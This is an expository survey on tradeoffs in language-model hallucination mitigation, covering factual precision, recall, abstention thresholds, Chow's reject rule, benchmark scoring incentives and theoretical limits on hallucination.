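# Tradeoffs between factual precision, informativeness and helpfulness in hallucination mitigation

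## What precision, informativeness and abstention mean

Large language models are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on them and answer questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. Hallucination mitigation is the work of making these models state fewer falsehoods, for example by training a model to say "I don't know", deleting doubtful sentences from a draft, or having the model search the web before it answers. These methods often reduce the number of false statements, but they often reduce the number of true ones too, because answers become shorter, vaguer or more hedged, or because the model declines questions it would have got right.

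### Hallucination

A hallucination here means a plausible falsehood stated as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three dates were plausible, and nothing in the wording warned the reader to check them.

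Researchers do not agree on the definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Other definitions include text that departs from a source document, faulty reasoning, or answers in which the model says it is unsure. Of the 24 first authors who replied to their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

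This disagreement affects scores. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" cannot lower its hallucination rate if that reply counts as a hallucination. But if the reply counts as a success, a model can get a perfect score by never answering. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting uncertain replies as a separate category. The definition above has the same effect, since a model that says it is unsure has not stated the claim as fact.

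### Counting claims

Most long answers are partly right, so they are usually split into atomic claims, each stating one piece of information that a reader can check separately. The sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July 1897" contains three, giving her nationality, profession and date of birth. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 such claims per ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

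Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, and it depends on which evidence is used. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, so a true claim missing from Wikipedia could count as unsupported. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3% by this measure.

Factual recall is the share of expected facts that an answer includes. It is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide which facts a good answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents on the question, split them into single facts, have a language model rate each fact for relevance and centrality, and keep the highest-rated ones. The measure F1@K uses a simpler method, dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed target number.

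F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), so it is low whenever either is low.

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, and each true claim covers one of the 20 facts that matter about the person. A mitigation method then rewrites the biography and leaves 8 claims, 7 of them true.

| Answer | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
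| Original | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After mitigation | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Ideal mitigation (only false claims removed) | 14 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The method removed five of the six false claims and seven of the fourteen true ones. A researcher who reported only precision would show a rise from 70% to 87.5%. The method did pick out false claims better than chance, since deleting twelve claims at random would have left precision at about 70%, but it was still far from ideal.

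The short biography may still be better for some purposes, despite its lower F1. F1 penalizes a missing fact and a false one about equally, but someone writing an obituary might prefer seven true claims and one false one to fourteen true claims and six false ones.

A refusal contains no false claims but also no information. Its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), so Min and colleagues average only over the prompts to which a model responds. They acknowledge that a model may therefore score higher by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts. In their data, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. Min and colleagues presume that abstaining helped ChatGPT's precision.

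### Four ways to lose content

Informativeness is how much correct and relevant content an answer gives. Recall is one measure of it, and some researchers instead count supported claims. An answer can lose informativeness in four ways. To illustrate them, suppose a model drafts the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born on 25 July 1897". The day is wrong by one, and the model has low confidence in the date.

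| What happens to the answer | Resulting text | What happens to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator. | Gone, including the correct month and year |
| Hedged | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born, I think, on 25 July 1897. | Still there and still wrong, with a warning |
| Made vaguer | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, born in July 1897. | True, but less exact |
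| Refused | I don't know enough about Amelia Earhart to answer. | Gone, along with her nationality and profession |

The vaguer version looks like the best of the four, but only because the date was wrong. Some low-confidence dates are correct. If the draft had given the correct date, 24 July, cutting it would have removed a true claim, hedging would have cast doubt on it, and the vaguer wording would have lost the day without making the claim more accurate.

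A hedge marks a claim as uncertain without withdrawing it. Scoring by counting claims handles hedges poorly. If a scorer removes "I think" before checking a claim, a wrong hedged claim gets the same penalty as a wrong confident one, although a reader may treat the two very differently.

Specificity is how narrow a claim is. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose replacing a doubtful claim with a less specific one that the model is more confident about. Their example is Google's Bard, which announced in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, though the first were taken nearly two decades earlier. "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still worth saying. They measure the information in a claim by how much it narrows down the people or things it could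 describe. By that measure, "born in July 1897" contains less information than the full date, since it fits roughly thirty times as many people.

Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Some of the literature uses the word more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals to help with something harmful. Safety refusals differ from abstention for lack of knowledge because a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may have the information to do so.

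### Coverage and risk

For short questions with one right answer, researchers usually count questions instead of claims. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers rather than declines. Risk is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly. Both terms come from older work on classifiers that may reject an input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended that work to deep networks that label images. One network in the paper mislabelled about 6.5% of images when it had to label all of them. When it labelled only the roughly 79% it was most confident about, its error rate was 0.9%. Plotting risk against coverage as the confidence cut-off changes gives a risk–coverage curve.

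Say a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. After training to abstain, it declines 40 of them and answers 60, getting 51 right and 9 wrong. Coverage is now 0.60, and risk, the share of answers that are wrong, has halved from 0.30 to 0.15. The hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, has fallen further, from 0.30 to 0.09, because declined questions stay in the denominator. The model also gives 19 fewer correct answers than before.

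Those 19 questions are cases of over-abstention, because the model declined them but would have answered them correctly. Published figures with similar names can measure something else. One formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues divides all abstentions on answerable questions by the number of answerable questions. In this example it gives 40%, because it also counts the 21 questions the model would have got wrong. To identify the 19, a researcher has to know what the model answers when it is not allowed to decline.

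How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer compared with the penalty for a blank. These penalties set an answer threshold, and answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it.

Long answers need a different notion of coverage, because a model can usually give part of a biography rather than all or none of it. Goren and colleagues define coverage as the information in the revised answer divided by the information in the original, and risk as the share of claims without support, which is one minus precision. If every claim in the 20-claim biography carries equal information, the mitigated version has a coverage of 0.40 and a risk of 0.125. Coverage differs from recall because it counts the one false claim that survived and ignores facts missing from the original answer.

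### How researchers first noticed the problem

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that people might answer falsely because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so, as the paper notes, a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful.

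TruthfulQA scores answers for informativeness as well as truth, and loosely compares the two to precision and recall. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The scores distinguish several ways an answer can lose content. Replying "I have no comment" to a question that has an answer gets 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness. The vague reply "Voodoo dolls have many uses" gets 0.2 for informativeness. A hedged falsehood, that people use around 10% of their brains but the speaker is not sure, gets 0.2 for truth and 0.7 for informativeness.

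The authors rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. Here are the results for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model.

| Model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

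The "helpful" prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It raised the share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points but the share that were both true and informative by only about 3, so nearly all of the additional true answers gave the asker little or no information. The tiny UnifiedQA model matched GPT-3's best truthfulness score, but hardly any of its answers were useful. A human participant with internet access gave answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

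These models are long obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the pattern has persisted. In tests of models that describe images, *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) still found that error rates and informativeness rose and fell together, and that most of the mitigation methods shifted both in the same direction.

### Informative and helpful

Helpfulness is whether an answer serves the person who asked. People confuse it with informativeness because the two often occur together, but an answer can be helpful without being informative, or the reverse.

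A more informative answer can be less helpful. If someone writing a photo caption asks what year Amelia Earhart was born, a biography with fourteen true claims is more informative than "1897" but less helpful. Suppose a tenant asks for the last day to appeal against an eviction order, and the model is unsure. "I don't know the deadline for your court; ring the clerk's office today" would score close to zero on a count of relevant facts because it doesn't give the date. But it is much more helpful than a confident wrong date, and probably more helpful than four accurate paragraphs on housing law.

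Jafari and colleagues object to fixed targets for recall because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, the level of detail requested and the underlying need. An evaluator can estimate informativeness from the text and a list of facts, but judging helpfulness also requires knowing who is asking and what that person will do next.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the tradeoff, and they support different conclusions. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. For instance, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from that training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how much later training and product design change that figure. Measurements show how large the tradeoff is for particular models on particular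 questions, but they are only as good as the scoring. Controlled training experiments compare models that differ in one aspect of their training, so they can identify what caused a difference, though often only for small models. Independent re-runs matter because a method's inventors choose their own comparisons, and a published gain may shrink when others compare the method with its rivals at the same coverage. Only user studies can reveal whether people prefer a hedge to a refusal, or notice the hedge at all, but participants may behave differently when the decision is their own. Observing deployed models covers the systems people really use, but outsiders seldom know what a developer changed between two versions, so they can record that accuracy and abstention moved together but can't say why.

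## When answering beats abstaining in theory

If a test takes off points for wrong answers, guessing pays only above a certain level of confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect an average score from answering of

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That value is the answer threshold.

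With λ = 3, the threshold is 3/4, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score. If a model is 60% likely to be right, answering scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. At 90%, answering scores 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = +0.6 points on average, so it should answer.

The same reasoning works for any three rewards, as long as abstaining earns more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. The threshold is then

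(abstain reward − wrong reward) / (correct reward − wrong reward)

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| +2 | +1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 |
| +1 | +0.75 | 0 | 3/4 |
| +0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 3/4 |

A model needs more confidence to justify answering under the +2/+1/−1 scheme than under +1/0/−1, even though a wrong answer scores −1 in both. Abstaining under +2/+1/−1 earns a point, so answering risks two points to gain one. The last three rows are the same scheme on different scales, because adding a constant to all three rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the threshold unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the form in the last row, in which a correct answer scores one minus the threshold and a wrong answer scores minus the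 threshold.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and electrical noise can corrupt. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

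Researchers now cite the version of this rule in a 1970 paper by Chow. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) describe it in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a wrong label has a loss of 1, a rejection has a fixed loss of ε, and the best classifier rejects an input whenever the chance of error is greater than ε. A rejection loss of 0.25 therefore gives an answer threshold of 0.75, the same as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers.

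Selective classification assigns no penalty to abstaining. Its designers either set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that in both cases the best strategy has the same form as Chow's, which is to answer only the inputs whose chance of error falls below a cut-off.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows its chances exactly. It is 95% likely to be right on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 10% on the last 10. If it follows the rule, it can expect these results:

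| Penalty | Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Risk | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 0.11 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.05 | 37 |

This model is perfectly calibrated, yet it still withholds 13 correct answers at a penalty of 3 and 37 at a penalty of 9. Even an ideal abstainer therefore has to withhold some correct answers to avoid errors. The first step down the table removes nine wrong answers and one right one, while the last removes six wrong answers and 24 right ones. A mitigation method that only makes a model more cautious moves it down this table. To improve on the tradeoff in the table, a method has to increase the model's knowledge or its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

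### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so the answer threshold is zero. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because developers choose models and methods by their scores, and this scoring rewards guessing.

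The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. An abstention always scores 0. One of the finitely many other replies must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero of being right, and therefore an expected score above zero. The result also holds for a model that can search the web, since guessing still beats abstaining when the search finds nothing.

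They also checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score below a partly invented answer.

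On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Scoring by accuracy alone can also penalize mitigation methods. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but a score that subtracts one point per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score also rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

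### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each question an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This penalty comes from solving the decision rule for λ, so a model that follows the instruction also gets the best expected score. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The September 2025 text mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold; the *Nature* article gives the correct figure of 3.

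Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as have some earlier hallucination tests. The proposal's additions are to show the model the penalty, which makes the test "open-rubric", and to include the penalty in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A single model may be best at every penalty setting if the test states the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, no model that makes mistakes can be best in general, because a bold model wins when the penalty is low and a cautious one wins when it is high.

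Kalai and colleagues call the ideal response to such a test behavioural calibration. The model answers when its probability of being right is above the target and abstains when it is below. One sentence in the September 2025 paper contradicts the paper's formula by recommending "I don't know" when the probability is above the target.

A model can be behaviourally calibrated without stating a probability. To test this, an evaluator can ask the same questions under several confidence targets and compare the results. In the 100-question example, the model answers 30 questions at a target of 0.75 that it declines at 0.9. If the model is calibrated, between 75% and 90% of those answers should be right, and 80% are.

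### Who sets the penalty

The formula gives the confidence threshold for a given penalty on wrong answers, but it doesn't help anyone choose the penalty. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. It should abstain when a nurse is checking a dose and an error is 100 times as bad as a correct answer is good, because the threshold is then about 99%. The harm from abstaining also varies, since a nurse with a reference book loses a minute and one without it may have to guess.

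Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm of a wrong answer depends on the context. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity of a lift. But they argue that matching penalties to real harm is impractical for a benchmark, because the penalty would differ by problem, application and group of users. Stating a confidence threshold makes the grading objective even if the number is arbitrary, and testing at several thresholds avoids relying on any one of them.

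This is a good answer for benchmarks but a weaker one for deployed systems because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well at every stated target and still misjudge the stakes when the nurse asks her question without giving one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties matched to the context could measure how well a model judges the stakes, but say that assessing different harms is challenging.

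Franc and colleagues also point out that the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection may be in different units, so a hospital may find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to compare the two. But a limit on the average error does not set a threshold for each answer. With a maximum error rate of 15%, the model in the 100-question example could answer the 70 easier questions and also 10 of those on which it is only 60% likely to be right, because the easier ones keep the average down. Anyone who receives one of those 10 answers has a 40% chance of being given a wrong one.

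### When confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but a model has only an estimate. If the penalty λ is 3 and the model's estimate is 80%, answering appears to gain 0.2 points on average. If the true probability is 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average. The loss compared with abstaining is (1 + λ) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold of 0.75, or 4 × 0.15. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use this formula to measure bad decisions, with the model's stated confidence in place of the true probability. They acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides the model's decision to answer.

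Older classifiers had the same problem. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) compared Chow's rule with a rule based on a classifier's ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off changes. In its experiments, Chow's rule was unsuitable when the probability estimates were unreliable.

Franc and colleagues show that, to decide when to abstain, a confidence score needs only to rank inputs by how likely the model is to be wrong. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, a developer can correct for this by using questions with known answers to raise the cut-off for answering. But no cut-off can separate true answers from false ones if the model is equally confident in both.

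A correction may also fail on new questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge which answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, were good enough to show, and calibrated its probabilities on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. On a second collection, NQ-Open, it scored higher than the uncorrected model's own calibrated confidence but lower than a system that always abstains. A system scores higher than always abstaining only if the share of its answers that are right is above the threshold.

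One advantage of stated penalties, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that they reveal overconfidence. The four frontier models they tested all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions gave the scoring, so each would have done better by never answering. They also argue that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has the harder task of working out how confident it is.

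### Partial answers

Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining works badly for long answers. To fit long answers into their analysis, Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%, so with a confidence threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write it, although on average 19 of its claims would be true. If the test instead scores each claim separately with the same threshold, every claim clears it and the model should write the whole biography.

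The scheme also has no category for a correct but less specific answer. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an exact date and 95% sure of the month, and the month alone is worth half a point. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, the exact date has an expected score of −0.6 and abstaining scores 0. The month is the best choice, with an expected score of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 3, or about +0.33. A grader who accepts only the full date would mark the month as wrong or as an abstention.

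Kalai and colleagues concede most of this. The 2025 paper calls the three categories a "false trichotomy" that ignores the size of an error and degrees of uncertainty, but defends them as better than two, which leave no room for "I don't know". The *Nature* article describes the scheme as deliberately simple and says it would be desirable to adapt benchmarks to hedges such as "I would guess". Their description of behavioural calibration is broader than their scoring. Under it, the model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, and that could be the month.

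### From a rational agent to a trained model

The derivation assumes an agent that knows the scoring, knows its chance of being right and chooses the option with the higher expected score. A language model may do none of these. Training with rewards makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. If a model hardly ever produces "I don't know" during training, there are few abstentions to reward, and a well-chosen penalty may change little. Terven and colleagues similarly point out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success, and their attempts to train a model with this reward gave no consistent gains. Telling a trained model the penalty may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose, though the models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly abstained more at higher thresholds.

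The proof about right-or-wrong grading has a similar limit. It shows that a test-taker who wants the highest accuracy should never abstain, but whether leaderboards keep hallucinations going depends on what developers do. The consistency check shows that a useful method can lower accuracy, but not that developers have dropped such methods for that reason. The pressure to maximize accuracy seems to have limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, and the model still declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also predicts errors from the first stage of training, before leaderboards have any effect, so the persistence of hallucinations doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. To find out, a developer would have to build two versions of the same model, choosing between candidates by accuracy for one and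 by a score that penalizes errors for the other, and compare how often each states falsehoods.

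## Why removing false claims also removes true ones

A method that deletes doubtful claims estimates which ones are false from a confidence signal, such as the probability the model assigns to its own words, how often a claim reappears when the model answers again, or a second model's rating. True claims tend to score higher than false ones, but the two groups overlap, so deleting low-scoring claims removes some true ones too. Even a perfectly calibrated model has this overlap, because one in five of the claims it rates at 80% is false.

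### The arithmetic of a filter

The precision of a filtered answer depends on the share of claims in the draft that are true (π), the share of true claims that the filter keeps (a) and the share of false claims that it keeps (b).

precision after filtering = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose a draft has 70 true claims and 30 false ones, and a filter keeps 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 49 true claims and 6 false ones. Precision rises from 70% to 89%, but the filter also removes 21 true claims.

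The same formula is simpler in odds, meaning the number of true claims for each false one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (a / b)

The draft has 2.33 true claims for each false one, and 99% precision requires 99 for each false one. The filter therefore has to keep true claims about 42 times as often as false ones, but the filter in the example keeps them only 3.5 times as often. If it still kept 70% of the true claims, it could let through only about 1.7% of the false ones, or half a claim out of 30. The required ratio falls to 11 if 90 of the draft's 100 claims are true and rises to 99 if only 50 are.

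### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

A developer can usually get more precision from the same filter by raising the cut-off, but this also removes more true claims. Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, with the centre for true claims 1.37 standard deviations higher. A cut-off that keeps 70% of the true claims then keeps 20% of the false ones, as in the example. The table shows how many true claims are left at each level of precision, for this filter and for two improvements. The first is a better signal, which puts the centres 2 standard deviations apart. The second is a better-informed model, which uses the original signal but has 90 true claims among the 100 in its draft.

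| Precision wanted | Original filter | Better signal | Better-informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46 | 63 | 90 |
| 95% | 26 | 52 | 79 |
| 99% | 3 | 24 | 25 |

Each column traces a Pareto frontier, the set of settings at which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse. A method can raise precision by moving the system down its column, as a stricter cut-off does, or by moving it to a better column. A reported rise in precision doesn't show which of these happened.

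These figures depend on the bell curves, and real scores may separate true claims from false ones less well. If one of the 30 false claims is a popular misconception that the model scores as highly as any true claim, no cut-off reaches 99% precision, because keeping all 70 true claims and that one false claim would give only 98.6%.

Retrieval, in which a system searches for documents before or after it writes, can improve the tradeoff between precision and informativeness. It can put more true claims in the draft, and it gives the filter evidence to check claims against. But when the search finds nothing, the filter cannot distinguish a true claim about a poorly documented subject from an invented one.

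### Facts that appear once in training

The arithmetic assumes a certain number of false claims in the draft, and there is a theoretical reason to expect some. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on the errors of a base model, which has completed its first stage of training but has not yet been adjusted to be an assistant.

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which a model can learn only by reading it. They assume that training documents are independent samples from one source, that each contains at most one such fact, and that these facts are all true. They also assume that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and that false statements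 far outnumber true ones. Under these conditions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The proof uses an old statistical estimate, in which the share of items that appear only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source would be new to the model. A calibrated model imitates the source, so roughly that share of its output will be statements it has never seen. Nearly all of these will be false, because few unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which.

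The minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once in the training data, in which case a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half of its lunch reports. References to published articles usually appear many times, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent them. It also doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules.

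Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, the limit is about 19% minus δ with a billion training examples, but only about 8% minus δ with a million, so the guarantee is weak for small training sets.

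They prove this by turning the language model into a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a question that the training data never answer, the model's output can't depend on the right answer. The proof can therefore treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training, and no classifier can identify such an answer better than chance. The limit is nearly tight. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is close to s.

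The theorem therefore depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective produces calibrated models, since a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can break calibration. Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning, which also reduced its hallucinations.

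In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) examine whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that truths are rare, they prove that any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. The only model that avoids hallucination in this setting repeats statements it has read, so it never states a new truth. This result assumes that a model can't judge which unseen statements are true, but a model that can reason from what it has read may be able to.

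### Avoiding errors by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues nevertheless deny that hallucinations are inevitable. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they give the reason that "language models can abstain when uncertain". Their example is a system made from a database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

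This correctly answers the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but it doesn't avoid the loss of content. The database system makes no errors because it declines to answer almost everything a person might ask. A general assistant could avoid all errors only by declining whenever it had any doubt, including on questions it would usually get right.

The number of right answers lost when a model abstains depends on how likely it was to answer correctly. If it declines 100 questions about birthdays it has never read, it loses almost nothing, because guessing would have produced about 99.7 wrong answers and 0.3 right ones. If it declines 100 questions on which it is 80% likely to be right, it gives up 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The singleton theorem describes the first case, where a model with perfect memory could answer everything it had read and decline the rest. The theorem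 therefore explains why a base model makes errors, but not why mitigation removes true claims. That loss comes from partial knowledge, which real models have. In the consistency check on SimpleQA, for example, Gemini 3 Pro withheld right answers to about a tenth of the questions.

Arguments that hallucination is inevitable usually leave out abstention. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any language model must get infinitely many such questions wrong, but their theorem allows the model to answer only yes or no. A system that ran each program for an hour, then said yes if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, would never be wrong. They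 object that refusal "reveals incompleteness". They and those who favor abstention therefore agree that a system can avoid error on these questions only by leaving some unanswered.

### Validity and breadth

A separate line of theory concerns how much a system can say if it must eventually stop making errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the model in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). An adversary picks a secret language, meaning a set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary reveals the strings one by one, and after each one the algorithm must name a member not yet revealed. The algorithm isn't told when it is wrong, and it succeeds if it makes no more errors after some point.

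Suppose the candidates are "all integers", "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", and so on, and the adversary has revealed 3, −5 and 10. An algorithm that names only positive numbers will never be wrong, because they belong to every candidate. But if the secret set is all the integers, it misses half of them. Naming −6 is a risk because the secret set may start at −5, and the adversary would never reveal the mistake, since it shows only members.

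Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidate languages. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), their algorithm keeps narrowing its provisional language, which keeps its output valid but may leave it generating only a tiny part of the secret language. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied whether an algorithm can avoid both problems. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The proof uses the idea that a generator that eventually produced all of the secret language and nothing else would reveal which language it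 was. But E. M. Gold had shown in 1967 that examples alone are not enough to identify the language in many collections, including the integer example.

Full breadth is a strict requirement, and the results are better for partial breadth. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Fan Wei with measuring breadth by density, roughly the share of the language that the algorithm eventually names. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that the best density an algorithm can guarantee is half that of the strings it is shown, or one half if the adversary reveals the whole language. One half is the natural ceiling because the adversary and the algorithm take turns, and the algorithm gets no credit for a string already revealed.

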